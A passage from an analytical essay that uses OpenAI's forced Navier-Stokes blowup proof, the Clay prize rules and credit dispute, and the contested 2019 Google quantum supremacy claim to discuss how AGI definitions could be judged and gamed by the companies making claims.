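The critics' case became stronger on 17 September, when three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), which reworks part of OpenAI's argument, lists the new proof under a title about the regularity of "asymptotically axisymmetric solutions" with "analytic forcing". An analytic function that is zero in one region is zero everywhere. OpenAI's force is zero outside a limited region but not inside it, so although it is smooth, it is not analytic. A zero force is analytic, so the theorem covers the unforced case, which is the one the experts cared about.

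Howlett concludes that OpenAI's result will never answer the question mathematicians really care about. That seems right for this method, but judging by its title, the theorem concerns flows that become nearly symmetric around an axis. A fluid without an outside force might therefore still blow up in some other shape.

It is less clear how contrived the force is. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) started from OpenAI's solution and showed that near every smooth flow there is another with the same starting velocity that blows up. For a fluid that starts at rest, there are forces arbitrarily close to any given force that cause a blowup, if the measure of closeness gives little weight to fine detail, but this is not true under a stricter measure. Such forces could still be rare, just as fractions are rare among the numbers on a line even though there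 are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. The result makes OpenAI's force look less like an isolated case, but it doesn't mean that a real fluid would ever encounter such a force.

### How the Clay rules apply

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, approved in 2018, limits eligibility to a complete solution to a problem "as it is defined in its official Problem description." A paper that answers closely related questions but not the specific ones in the description does not count.

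The problem's wording helps OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which uses an outside force, and excludes results that some experts might find more natural. OpenAI's own Euler blowup involves no outside force, but it doesn't qualify because the Euler equations are not on the institute's list. Alpöge and Buckmaster's Euler result is excluded for the same reason.

Another rule does not apply to Navier–Stokes, though it appears to fit the critics' complaint almost perfectly. If a counterexample resolves a problem as stated, but the original problem survives once someone rewords it or removes a special case, the institute may give the author a small prize from other funds and leave the million-dollar prize open. The Navier–Stokes question does survive without the force. But the rule exempts two Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, a question about the limits of efficient computation.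 For these, a resolution "in either direction" gets the standard evaluation for the full prize, presumably because both problems were posed as open in either direction, and the Navier–Stokes description set out in advance which breakdowns would count.

The institute still has some room to consider the problem's purpose. A solution must have "satisfactorily answered the questions raised by" the description, and the institute alone decides whether it has. Refusing the prize on this ground would be hard, since statement C raises a question and OpenAI answered it. But the institute may interpret or modify its rules as it sees fit, its decisions are final, and it doesn't have to explain them.

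OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took this as a sign that the company doubted whether a proof with a force was eligible, but the inference is weak because the problem description plainly allows a force. Nobody can claim the prize in the usual sense anyway, since the institute accepts neither direct submissions nor requests for recognition. It follows the published literature and makes its own decision, at least two years after a solution appears in a suitable journal. OpenAI may have meant that it would decline the money.

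The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet taken a position on the force. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, welcomed the news that the problem had "apparently been settled", referred readers to the existing rules for evaluation and credit, and called the process "deliberately unhurried". It did not mention OpenAI or statement C. It said the purpose of the prizes includes encouraging work that deepens human understanding, but the rules don't make this a condition for winning one.

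The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), published a day earlier, called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics. The society didn't discuss the force as a possible loophole either. It was more concerned about who deserved credit and about OpenAI's use of a model that other mathematicians couldn't access.

### The dispute over credit

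Both sides agree on part of the story. OpenAI says it began its effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised they were about Alpöge and Buckmaster. After its own proof passed the Lean check, it contacted them and offered a joint announcement, believing they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It recognises that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

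Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from the pair's work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), he also raised the possibility that private material they had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role. He alleged that Bubeck wanted to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for a competitor. He said that when he threatened to make their dealings public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" According to Scientific American, Buckmaster said he did not know how OpenAI had reconstructed the details of the pair's approach so quickly.

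OpenAI denies using the pair's work. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that nobody accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI had not used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI conceded that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped to improve its models, a possibility it called "unlikely" but could not rule out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appeared to be different, but Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

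OpenAI could have thought of using a force without a tip. It says it covered all four statements, and statement C plainly allows a force. But a rumour that a famous problem has been solved is useful even without details, because it suggests that the problem is worth several million dollars of computing.

Lean can check that a proof's conclusion follows from its premises, but not whether its ideas were original or copied. OpenAI offered to show Alpöge and Buckmaster its prompts, which would be evidence of what its researchers told the agents, but not of what the model had learned in training. As The Next Web pointed out, nobody outside the company can inspect what the model learned.

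Under its rules, the Clay Institute pays special attention to whether a solution "depends crucially on insights published prior" to it. It may name the earlier authors in the prize citation or recommend that they share the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a good case for at least a mention. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and the European Mathematical Society noted that OpenAI's strategy was closely related to theirs. The society also pointed out that OpenAI's references include three of their papers, some presumably written with Zheng. One version of OpenAI's paper reviews earlier work without naming Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa or Zheng, so the company seems to have changed this part at some point.

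The rule is harder to apply to Alpöge and Buckmaster. They published half a day before OpenAI but two days after OpenAI's agents finished the proof, and the rule doesn't specify which date counts. It also covers only published insights, while their complaint is about what may have leaked before publication. If the institute cannot decide who deserves the credit, it may award no prize at all.

### What this means for definitions of AGI

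When a criterion offers several ways to succeed, it is only as demanding as the easiest one. OpenAI assigned agents to all four statements, and the two that allowed a force were proved first. AI companies would have good reason to treat a definition of AGI the same way. If a system needs to pass only eight of the ten tasks proposed by Marcus and Brundage, its developer can ignore the two hardest, which may be the ones critics care about most.

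A harness could play much the same role as the force. Suppose a panel allows any software around the model, and a company builds an elaborate harness that guides an ordinary model through every test. The company would have met the definition, but many people would feel that it had answered a different question. For each kind of help it allows, a panel could ask in advance whether it would accept a success that depended entirely on that help.

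When the literal wording and the purpose conflict, someone other than the claimant should decide what the words mean. The claimant will prefer the literal reading, and rivals will appeal to whichever purpose the claimant has failed to meet. The Clay rules name an interpreter with no stake in the result, and even Fefferman's opinion of his own text doesn't bind it. OpenAI, by contrast, decided for itself what its Microsoft contract meant until the two companies agreed on a panel.

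If judges could freely appeal to a criterion's purpose, no claimant could rely on the published wording, because a judge who dislikes a result can nearly always find a deeper question that it leaves open. The Clay Institute's small-prize rule is a useful compromise, even though it doesn't cover the case where it now seems most needed. An AGI panel could similarly rule that a system met the definition as written but left the main question open, and explain why. The company would get credit for what it had done but couldn't claim more than that in its advertising.

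Sometimes the wording really is faulty, as an earlier episode with the same problem suggests. In *Solutions to Three-Dimensional Navier-Stokes Equations for Incompressible Fluids* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), Jormakka noticed that the conditions for repeating space did not explicitly require the pressure to repeat. Jormakka took a simple repeating flow and added a pressure that keeps rising across all of space. This accelerates all the fluid until its speed becomes infinite at a chosen moment. Jormakka argued that the paper solved the Clay problem as stated, and in a later version discussed how to correct the statement.

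The institute's copy of the description now ends with an undated correction that requires the pressure to repeat. It is unclear whether Jormakka's paper prompted it. The correction seems fair, because a pressure that rises forever is in effect an outside force, and it is hard to believe that anyone meant to allow it.

Removing the force from statement C would change the problem rather than correct it. Fefferman put the force there deliberately, and OpenAI relied on it. If mathematicians want a prize for the version without a force, they can offer a new one. An AGI panel could likewise judge each claim under the wording that applied when the company made it, and apply any substantive change only to later claims. To tell a correction from a change, the panel would need to know why each clause is there. Fefferman's remark about leeway is the only reason he gave for his four statements, and it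 doesn't explain why two of them allow a force. A panel should write down its reasons while it drafts the definition, before any company has a stake in how the clauses are read.

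## The 2019 quantum supremacy experiment and its evidence

In October 2019, Google announced that its Sycamore processor had reached quantum supremacy. Unlike OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which a computer could check line by line, this claim was about a calculation whose output no computer could check at the time. Google's evidence came from easier calculations and an estimate of how long a supercomputer would need for the hard one.

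### The term and the task

The physicist John Preskill introduced the term "quantum supremacy" in a talk in Brussels in October 2011. In the written version, *Quantum computing and the entanglement frontier* (2012), he looked forward to quantum systems that could perform tasks that ordinary digital ("classical") computers cannot. He admitted that nobody had proved such tasks exist, though most of the field believed they do. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’* (2019), he meant the term to apply whether or not the task was useful. A team could therefore choose the task that best suited a quantum computer.

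An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of both. 53 qubits can be in a combination of all 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) possible strings of zeros and ones, but measuring them produces only one of these strings. A quantum program, or circuit, is a sequence of operations, called gates, that act on the qubits and make some strings more likely than others.

Google's team used random circuits because they have no structure that a classical computer could exploit. Sycamore had 54 qubits, one of which was broken. In each cycle, every working qubit went through one of three operations picked by a pseudo-random number generator, and then pairs of neighbouring qubits interacted in a fixed pattern. The hardest circuits had 20 cycles, with 1,113 gates on single qubits and 430 on pairs. At the end of each run, the team measured all the working qubits, recorded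 the resulting string of bits and ran the same circuit again.

The task was to sample from the circuit's output, which means producing strings with the probabilities that the circuit prescribes. In *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor*, Martinis and Boixo (2019) announced that the chip had produced a million strings this way in 200 seconds. They estimated that the world's fastest supercomputer would take 10,000 years to produce a similar output.

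### Measuring a very noisy chip

Sycamore's gates sometimes fail, so the team needed to measure how closely its output strings followed the ideal probabilities. Counting how often each string appeared wouldn't work, because with 9 quadrillion possible strings, a few million runs will almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

The team used a statistic called the cross-entropy benchmark, or XEB:

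F = 2ⁿ⟨P(x)⟩ − 1

Here n is the number of qubits and x is a string that the chip produced. P(x), which a classical computer has to calculate, is the probability that an error-free version of the circuit would produce x. The angle brackets stand for the average over all the strings from the chip.

If the chip produces strings uniformly at random, the average of P(x) is 1/2ⁿ and F = 0. An error-free chip produces the likely strings more often, which raises the average. In a long enough random circuit, the share of strings with a probability near y/2ⁿ is proportional to e^(−y), so most strings are less likely than average and a few are several times more likely. The share of an error-free chip's output that comes from these strings is proportional to y·e^(−y). The average of y over its output is the integral of y²e^(−y) from zero to infinity, which is 2, so the average of P(x) is 2/2ⁿ and F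 = 1.

Between these extremes, F is roughly the fraction of runs without an error, because a single error usually scrambles the output. The team's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) reports an F of 0.00224 for the hardest circuits, so about one run in 450 was error-free. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) describes such a result as 2,000 valid samples in a million, with no way to tell which ones are valid.

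A measured value as close to zero as 0.00224 could be luck. For one random string, 2ⁿP(x) differs from its average by about 1 (its standard deviation), and averaging over N strings reduces the error to about 1/√N.

| Samples | Standard error | Standard errors above F = 0 | Standard errors above F = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.0010 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 million | 0.0006 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 30 million | 0.00018 | 12 | 6.8 |

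With a million samples, a chip that produced pure noise would score this high about once in 80 attempts. Physicists would not accept a major discovery on those odds, so the team ran ten different circuits and collected 3 million samples from each. The advertised 200 seconds is long enough to do the task, but at that speed, collecting enough samples to show that the chip is doing it takes about 100 minutes.

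The result also had to be far enough above zero that a classical computer couldn't easily match it. A classical computer can imitate a noisy chip with fidelity F by doing only a fraction F of the full simulation, so noisier chips are easier to match. The team chose 0.001 as the threshold because it estimated that a classical machine would still need 5,000 years to reach that level. It also measured how much the chip's performance drifted over 17 hours and added an allowance of 4.4 percent for the drift. With that allowance, the result was about six standard errors above 0.001.

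Drift posed a limited threat to the claim because it changes the size of a real signal but can't produce a signal from pure noise. The supplement makes this point and describes the six standard errors as conservative.

Sycamore failed 99.8 percent of the time, and the team in effect defined the task as sampling at the level of accuracy that the chip could reach. The team applied this seemingly generous standard to the classical computer too, so the 10,000 years is the estimated time for a classical computer to produce a sample as bad as Sycamore's. The comparison would have been seriously flawed if the classical computer had been required to produce a perfect sample.

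### Extrapolating to the hardest circuits

Calculating F requires knowing P(x), which has to come from a classical simulation of the circuit. F can therefore be calculated only for circuits that a classical computer can feasibly simulate, and those circuits don't demonstrate quantum supremacy. The supplement describes this tension as "at the heart of quantum supremacy".

Preskill had already pointed out that some quantum tasks avoid the problem. Factoring a large number is hard, but a classical computer can easily check the factors by multiplying them. OpenAI's proof was similar, since checking it took far less work than finding it. For many other quantum calculations, Preskill expected that researchers might have to check one quantum computer against another. Sycamore was much too noisy to factor large numbers, so Google's team had to find an indirect check.

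Its solution relied on the fact that F depends mainly on how many gates there are and how good they are, whereas the cost of simulation depends heavily on how they are arranged. The team drew a line across the chip that divided the qubits into two groups. Removing some of the gates that cross this line makes the circuit much easier to simulate but hardly changes the number of opportunities for error. The supplement gives these figures for the circuits with 53 qubits and 20 cycles:

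| Circuit | Two-qubit gates | Gates across the line | Could the team calculate F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 430 | 35 | No |
| Elided (some crossing gates removed) | 408 | 13 | Yes, at considerable cost |
| Patch (all crossing gates removed) | 395 | 0 | Yes, cheaply |

The team first tested the method on circuits that it could simulate in full. Patch circuits typically gave values within about 5 percent of those of the full circuits, and at worst within 10 percent. Elided circuits did slightly better. Their values averaged 1.01 times those of the full circuits and varied by about 5 percent. The team also ran all 53 qubits for 14 cycles with a gate pattern that is easier to simulate, and calculated F directly.

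The error rates of individual gates and measurements gave a separate prediction. If errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run is the product of the chances that each gate and each measurement works. For the 20-cycle circuit, this is about 0.0015 using Sycamore's average success rates and 0.0024 using the median rates. These are rough estimates. The team used the measured error of each individual gate and found that the resulting predictions for patch circuits were within 10 to 20 percent of the results.

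The value of 0.00224 came from the elided circuits. Nobody had measured F for the full 20-cycle circuits, which were supposed to be beyond any classical computer. The main evidence that Sycamore could run the full circuits was therefore its performance on the elided ones, which were very similar.

That inference would fail if something went wrong only in the full circuits. Some sceptics doubted that large quantum computers were possible, for example because quantum information might become too fragile as the number of qubits grows. Patch circuits barely test this worry, because their two halves never interact. The elided circuits are better evidence. They use all 53 qubits and omit only 22 of the 430 two-qubit gates. According to the supplement, the 13 gates remaining between the two halves link them about as strongly as in the full circuit. For the inference to fail, an unknown effect would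 have had to disrupt the full circuits but not the elided ones, which seems unlikely, though the experiment didn't rule it out.

Later calculations supported the extrapolation. *Multi-Tensor Contraction for XEB Verification of Quantum Circuits* (2021) used Google's published samples to calculate F directly for full circuits of 12, 14 and 16 cycles, and confirmed the indirect estimates. *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021) found values slightly below the estimates, with 1.34 percent against 1.4 percent for 12 cycles and 0.73 percent against 0.9 percent for 14. The uncertainty was 0.1 percentage points, so even the larger gap could be due to chance.

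These checks were possible only because classical simulation had become much more efficient, and that improvement weakened Google's claim that classical computers couldn't do the task. With this kind of circuit, a direct check of the chip's output always shows that a classical computer can handle that circuit too.

Physicists have since looked for checks that don't have this drawback. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) describes one from Google's larger experiments of 2023. The team ran a circuit and then ran it backwards, which should return every qubit to zero, and counted how often this happened. The paper reports that the result agreed with the other estimates of F for a circuit with 70 qubits. Another approach hides a secret structure in the circuit, so that anyone who knows the secret can check the samples without a full simulation. *Classical sampling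 of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026) mentions schemes of this kind, though a classical computer may also be able to exploit the hidden structure.

### Where the 10,000 years came from

*Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2022) separates two claims that the announcement had combined: that the fidelity F was above 0.001, and that a classical supercomputer would need 10,000 years to produce a similar sample. The evidence about elided circuits and error rates concerns only the chip, so it could be sound even if a classical computer could do the same task quickly.

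For the classical side, the team wanted to use the best simulation method it knew. The most direct method tracks all 2⁵³ strings at once, which takes at least 18 petabytes of memory. No supercomputer had more than about 3 petabytes, so the team ruled this out. It instead chose a method that simulates the two halves of the chip separately and adds up all the ways the gates between them could have acted. This needs much less memory but an enormous number of separate runs.

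A perfect simulation would take 4³⁰ runs, or about a quintillion. Matching F = 0.002 takes one five-hundredth of that. The team timed the first 1,000 runs, which took an average of 246 seconds each on one processor core. At that rate, the calculation would take roughly 18,000 years on a machine with a million cores, and the team reported the rounder figure of 10,000. At Google's cloud prices, it would have cost about $3.1 trillion.

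The team had therefore timed less than one run in a trillion. The total time is still fairly predictable, because the runs are independent and similar. The weak point is the choice of method. The estimate shows that a classical computer needs at most about 10,000 years, since the chosen method would finish by then, but the supremacy claim requires every classical method to take a very long time. *The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy* (2017) had already warned that a supremacy experiment has to prove both an upper and a lower bound.

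Nobody knows how to prove such a lower bound for a particular circuit. Theorists have strong arguments that the difficulty of simulating random circuits grows extremely fast with the number of qubits, but these arguments depend on unproven assumptions and mostly concern arbitrarily large circuits. They don't give the number of years needed to simulate 53 qubits for 20 cycles. The team acknowledged this in the supplement, where it called the difficulty of classical simulation "a moving target". It also described an improvement it hadn't programmed, which could have made the simulation 16 times faster.

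The team defended its claim by citing its huge margin. Brooks Foxen, one of its members, told Signal Integrity Journal that better hardware and algorithms would probably reduce the 10,000-year estimate, but that the chip was currently 1.5 billion times faster. IBM immediately replied that its Summit supercomputer could do the task in 2.5 days, and the Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* (2019) covered this objection alongside the announcement. According to *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023), other groups had by 2023 found algorithms ten orders of magnitude faster than Google's, an improvement larger than the whole margin.

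### Claims that AI outperforms humans

Quantum supremacy depends on how well classical computers can perform, and OpenAI's definition of AGI likewise depends on how well people can perform. A developer can measure its own system carefully and still be wrong about whether it has built AGI because it underestimated people.

Suppose a company gives 50 people a test, and its AI system beats their average score. The test shows that people can do at least as well as those 50 did, but not that they couldn't do better with more time, higher pay, familiar tools or a week's practice. Google's timing of its own simulator had the same limitation. In both cases, the claim is about the best that people or classical computers could do, but the evidence comes from one attempt.

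The claimant also has little reason to look hard for a better attempt. Google's team deserves some credit for building several simulators, running one on Summit and publishing its reasoning in enough detail for rivals to attack. Even so, it missed much better methods that people with a stake in finding them discovered later. An AGI panel could therefore give the human side of a comparison to someone who wants the humans to win. That person could recruit specialists, train them and let them work in teams, within a budget the panel sets.

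Google kept its comparison fair by allowing the classical computer to be as inaccurate as Sycamore. Burnell and colleagues propose equal conditions for AI tests, which arguably means that if a system gets a hundred attempts at a problem and a program picks the best answer, people should get several attempts too. It is harder to decide whether people may use AI. Many professionals now do, so a ban would compare the system with people working without AI, which nobody in some offices still does. But if the people taking the test may use the system being tested, it could hardly outperform them unless they used it badly.

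*The Road to Quantum Computational Supremacy* quotes a definition that refers to known algorithms and existing supercomputers. Under this definition, a supremacy claim can be true one year and out of date the next, even if nobody made a mistake. A new element can't lose its status in this way, because its atomic number doesn't depend on what other laboratories can do. An AGI panel could avoid some confusion by ruling that a system outperformed a particular group of people, with particular tools, on a particular date.

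A large margin gives some protection against a poor estimate of the competitor's performance, and Google's margin was a factor of 1.5 billion. An AI system that scores a few points above a group of paid volunteers has almost no such protection, so a panel could reverse the result by recruiting more skilled people.

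## How rivals tested the quantum claim

Nobody had the authority to rule on Google's claim, so its standing depended on whether anyone could do the same task quickly on a classical computer. IBM, which was also building quantum computers, replied first, in October 2019.

Google had ruled out tracking all 2⁵³ strings at once because no supercomputer had enough memory. Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, proposed using disk storage as well. The task needed 64 petabytes, and Summit had about 250 petabytes of disk space. Disks are slow, so the IBM team arranged the calculation to move data between disk and memory only five times. These transfers would still take up about three quarters of the estimated running time of two and a half days.

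The result would have been far better than Sycamore's, because it would have included the exact probability of every string. The method also scales well to longer circuits. Simulating 36 cycles, nearly twice as many, would take only six and a half days. But it scales poorly with the number of qubits, because each one doubles the storage needed, and a 55th would have exceeded the capacity of Summit's disks.

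IBM's team openly acknowledged that it had not run the calculation and had based its estimate on published speeds and internal benchmarks. Like Google's 10,000 years, the estimate was an extrapolation by a company with a stake in the answer. But IBM's case was easier to make because it only had to describe one fast method.

Google already had some warning that its estimate might not last. According to *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim*, the team found an efficient classical algorithm in May 2019 for the circuits it had planned to use. It switched to a different pattern of gates that the algorithm couldn't handle, but had little evidence that the new pattern would resist similar improvements in classical algorithms.

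### Doing the task on classical chips

The algorithm Google found was related to tensor networks, the approach that eventually overturned the 10,000-year figure. A tensor network treats each gate as a small table of numbers and connects the tables wherever one gate's output is another's input. Multiplying the tables together and summing over the connections gives the probability of a string. The order of these steps makes an enormous difference to the amount of computation needed. *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi et al., 2026), a review of such challenges, reports that an early method for finding good orders cut the estimated running time on Summit to 195 days.

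Three later groups ran calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), which are also used for AI: Pan and Zhang (*Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, 2021); Pan, Chen and Zhang (*Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, 2021); and Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (*Leapfrogging Sycamore*, 2024).

| Source | Hardware | Time | Output | XEB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
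| Google, 2019 | Sycamore | 10 minutes | 3 million strings | 0.002 |
| Pan and Zhang, March 2021 | 60 GPUs | 5 days | 1 million related strings | 0.739 |
| Pan and colleagues, November 2021 | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | 1 million independent strings | 0.0037 (estimated) |
| Zhao and colleagues, June 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | 86 seconds | 3 million independent strings | 0.002 |

Pan and Zhang's score was over 300 times Sycamore's, but they hadn't done the same task. They calculated exact probabilities for about 2 million strings that all had zeros in the same 32 of the 53 positions, which let them do the most demanding part of the computation once and reuse the result. A real sample would almost never contain even two strings with zeros in the same 32 positions. Together, the 2 million strings scored almost exactly zero. They then kept only the likeliest strings, slightly less than half of the total.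 With this kind of distribution, keeping the likeliest fraction q of the strings gives a score of ln(1/q), which here is about 0.74.

In November, Pan and colleagues removed this shortcut and produced independent strings. Because Sycamore's output was noisy, they could use an approximate calculation, so they cut eight connections in the network. Each cut made the calculation easier but halved its fidelity, leaving it at 1/256, and a smaller simplification reduced it to 0.0037. This was still higher than Sycamore's fidelity. They believed they were the first to solve the task classically in practice, and they published their samples and code. Sycamore was still about 270 times faster for the same number of strings, though they estimated that a top supercomputer could ideally finish in a few dozen seconds.

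Zhao and colleagues finally beat Sycamore's time of ten minutes. Their program did only 0.03 percent of the full calculation, which would normally give a score of about 0.0003. It then considered about 3 billion candidate strings and kept the 3 million that its rough calculation rated most likely, which raised the score sevenfold. Without this selection, the GPU cluster would have needed about seven times as long to reach the same score, or almost exactly as long as Sycamore. The whole lead therefore came from what Zhao and colleagues call a flaw in the statistic. More GPUs would have given the same lead without using the flaw, since the running time fell in proportion to their number.

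The paper also says it refutes Google's energy claim, but its own figures don't support this. The GPUs used 13.7 kilowatt-hours, while Sycamore used 4.3 for cooling water.

### Spoofing

Spoofing means scoring well on a statistic without doing the task it is supposed to measure. *Limitations of Linear Cross-Entropy as a Measure for Quantum Advantage* (Gao, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a spoofing program that leaves out a few gates so that the circuit splits into smaller circuits, which are easy to simulate. On a single GPU, the program took seconds to reach between 2 and 12 percent of the scores from experiments by Google and by the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), including 8 percent for Sycamore's hardest circuits.

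This works because the XEB score and the fidelity combine differently when a system has separate parts. Suppose a program simulates two unconnected halves of a circuit, each with a fidelity of 0.1 and a score of 0.1. The fidelity of the whole is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but its score is 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21. Google had avoided this problem in its own patch circuits by scoring the halves separately and multiplying the results.

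Gao and colleagues' program reached only 8 percent of Sycamore's score. But they also found that if engineers added qubits without reducing the error rate, a chip's score would fall quickly while the program's would generally improve. Larger experiments could therefore become easier to spoof.

They distinguished between an honest setting and an adversarial one. In the honest setting, a laboratory runs the circuit on a quantum chip. If the errors are independent, the XEB score is a good estimate of the fidelity, and they expected it to be only a few percent too high in the recent experiments. In the adversarial setting, any program may compete, so a high score doesn't prove that the program simulated the circuit. Google could still use XEB to measure its own chip, but the score alone was weak evidence of quantum supremacy.

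Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2023) tested this objection in *Phase Transitions in Random Circuit Sampling* by adding noise to circuits whose two halves were only weakly connected. The score matched the fidelity when there was less noise, but overstated it when there was enough noise to make the halves behave almost independently. The team calculated that a chip making fewer than 0.47 errors per cycle was safely within the range where the score matches the fidelity, and reported that its newer experiments had error rates well below this limit.

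### The statistical audit

Gil Kalai, Yosef Rinott and Tomer Shoham examined whether the chip had performed as Google said. Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had predicted that noisy quantum devices could not achieve quantum supremacy. The three acknowledged in *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* that this prediction may have biased his assessment.

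Kalai began asking Google for data in October 2019. The company uploaded its samples, circuit descriptions and calculated probabilities in stages until June 2022. It supplied no larger samples and refused to share its full calibration software, which it considered proprietary. The auditors called the discussions congenial and said Google had met most of their requests, but thought most of the material should have accompanied the original paper.

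They confirmed Google's fidelity calculations as far as their computers allowed and found its statistical methods sound. They also credited a 2022 calculation by Liu and colleagues with confirming the result for the hardest circuits, the ones Google could only estimate indirectly. But they had three concerns:

- **The samples did not fit Google's basic noise model**, in which each run is either perfect or completely random. Google replied that it had never necessarily assumed this model.
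- **Google's predictions seemed too accurate.** The fidelities it calculated from individual error rates were usually right to within 10 to 20 percent. Google explained that its estimates of the individual error rates were off by about 20 percent, but in random directions, so most of the mistakes cancelled out. For one 53-qubit circuit, this argument gives an expected deviation of about 9 percent. The auditors doubted that the errors were independent and the estimates unbiased.
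- **The calibration worked surprisingly well.** Google had tuned pairs of qubits separately, yet the combined settings seemed close to the best possible for the whole chip.

The calibration also confused outside experts, because it partly adjusted the description of the circuit to fit the chip. Google improved this description a few days after running the experiment. A German research centre used the older version for one 39-qubit circuit and got a lower fidelity, and the reason was unclear until the auditors learned it in discussions with Google.

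Google's predictions are still disputed. Google never supplied the error rates of individual two-qubit gates, so Kalai, Shoham and Voelkmann (2025), in *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*, read them off a figure in the original paper. The predictions they calculated differed substantially from Google's, and they concluded that even the results for 10 to 20 qubits were inconclusive.

That conclusion seems too strong. Google had told them that its predictions also allowed for small drifts in the error rates, which may explain part of the gap. More importantly, the fidelities that other groups calculated directly from the samples don't depend on the predictions. The gap is still a fair reason to want the missing data.

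### What the contest settled

The experiment has held up well, but the 10,000-year figure has not. In a 2023 paper, Google itself estimated that Frontier, a newer supercomputer, could do the 2019 task in about six seconds.

In the same paper, Google renewed the claim with larger experiments. It estimated that Frontier would need 50 years to match a million samples from a 70-qubit circuit. For a 67-qubit circuit with 32 cycles, it estimated 10,000 years if the calculation used all of Frontier's memory, and 12 years if it also used the disks, which addressed IBM's earlier objection. Google left practical limits on moving the data out of both figures for the 67-qubit circuit.

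No judge ruled on the 2019 contest, so people still describe its outcome differently. *Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* calls the claim "largely (but not fully) refuted". *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* says the techniques available by 2023 weakly refuted it. Kshetrimayum and colleagues consider the 2024 result the first strong refutation. These differences matter little in practice, because everyone can see what each group computed and how long it took.

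### Later claims and challenges

Researchers now mostly use the term "quantum advantage", and several companies and universities have claimed to have achieved it. In December 2020 a USTC team announced a photon experiment that it said would take a supercomputer 2.5 billion years to simulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote at the time, in *Chinese BosonSampling experiment*, that one or two reviewers couldn't vet such a claim and that the whole community should try to "knock it down". Some of the sceptics were current and former members of Google's team, who had defended their own claim a year earlier.

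IBM also went from challenging quantum claims to making one. In 2023 it used a 127-qubit chip to simulate a magnetic material and reported results that seemed out of reach for classical methods. According to Kshetrimayum and colleagues, one classical program soon calculated the results that could be checked exactly, more accurately than the chip and in about two seconds per data point. For the longest circuits, the classical methods disagreed with one another under some conditions, so the comparison with the chip was inconclusive there.

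D-Wave, which builds a more specialised type of quantum computer, claimed in 2025 to have run simulations of magnetic materials that would take Frontier millions of years. It based this estimate on a tensor-network method designed for one-dimensional systems, although its problems were mostly two- and three-dimensional. Challengers used networks shaped like the materials, and beat D-Wave's accuracy on two of the lattices it had used and matched it on a third. But they didn't attempt the most complex lattices, the largest three-dimensional cases or the longest runs, so they refuted only part of the claim. Kshetrimayum and colleagues think D-Wave should have tried better-suited methods first. All four work for Multiverse Computing, which sells software based on tensor networks, but their criticism seems fair. Google had made a similar mistake in 2019 by relying on a single method.

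Google announced a larger random-circuit experiment in December 2024 on its 105-qubit Willow chip, which Aaronson described in *The Google Willow thing*. In its 2025 "Quantum Echoes" experiment, Google tried to make the output easier to check. The chip runs a circuit forward, disturbs one qubit and runs the circuit backward, and repeating this shows how the disturbance spreads. The result is a single number instead of a collection of random strings, so another good enough quantum computer should be able to reproduce it. For 65 qubits, Google estimated that each circuit would take 3.2 years on the Frontier supercomputer, against 2.1 hours on Willow. By that estimate Willow is about 13,000 times faster, a much smaller advantage than the factor of more than a billion that Google claimed in 2019. Like the 2019 figure, it depends on the classical methods that Google's team tried.

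IBM and its partners now maintain a public Quantum Advantage Tracker, which sets claims against the best available classical methods. It gives challengers an obvious place to start, but it is not a neutral court, since IBM also makes claims. On 30 July 2026 the company announced three at once, in IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, each with a built-in way to check the results:

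- With the University of Chicago, IBM sampled from circuits on 70 error-protected qubits in about 15 minutes, using a code that also provides evidence of the output's fidelity.
- With the software company Qedma and others, it simulated the physics of materials on up to 74 qubits. IBM (2026) reported that several leading classical methods failed to give consistent answers.
- With the company Algorithmiq, it simulated an irregular quantum material and validated the process of the computation instead of comparing the answer with a classical one.

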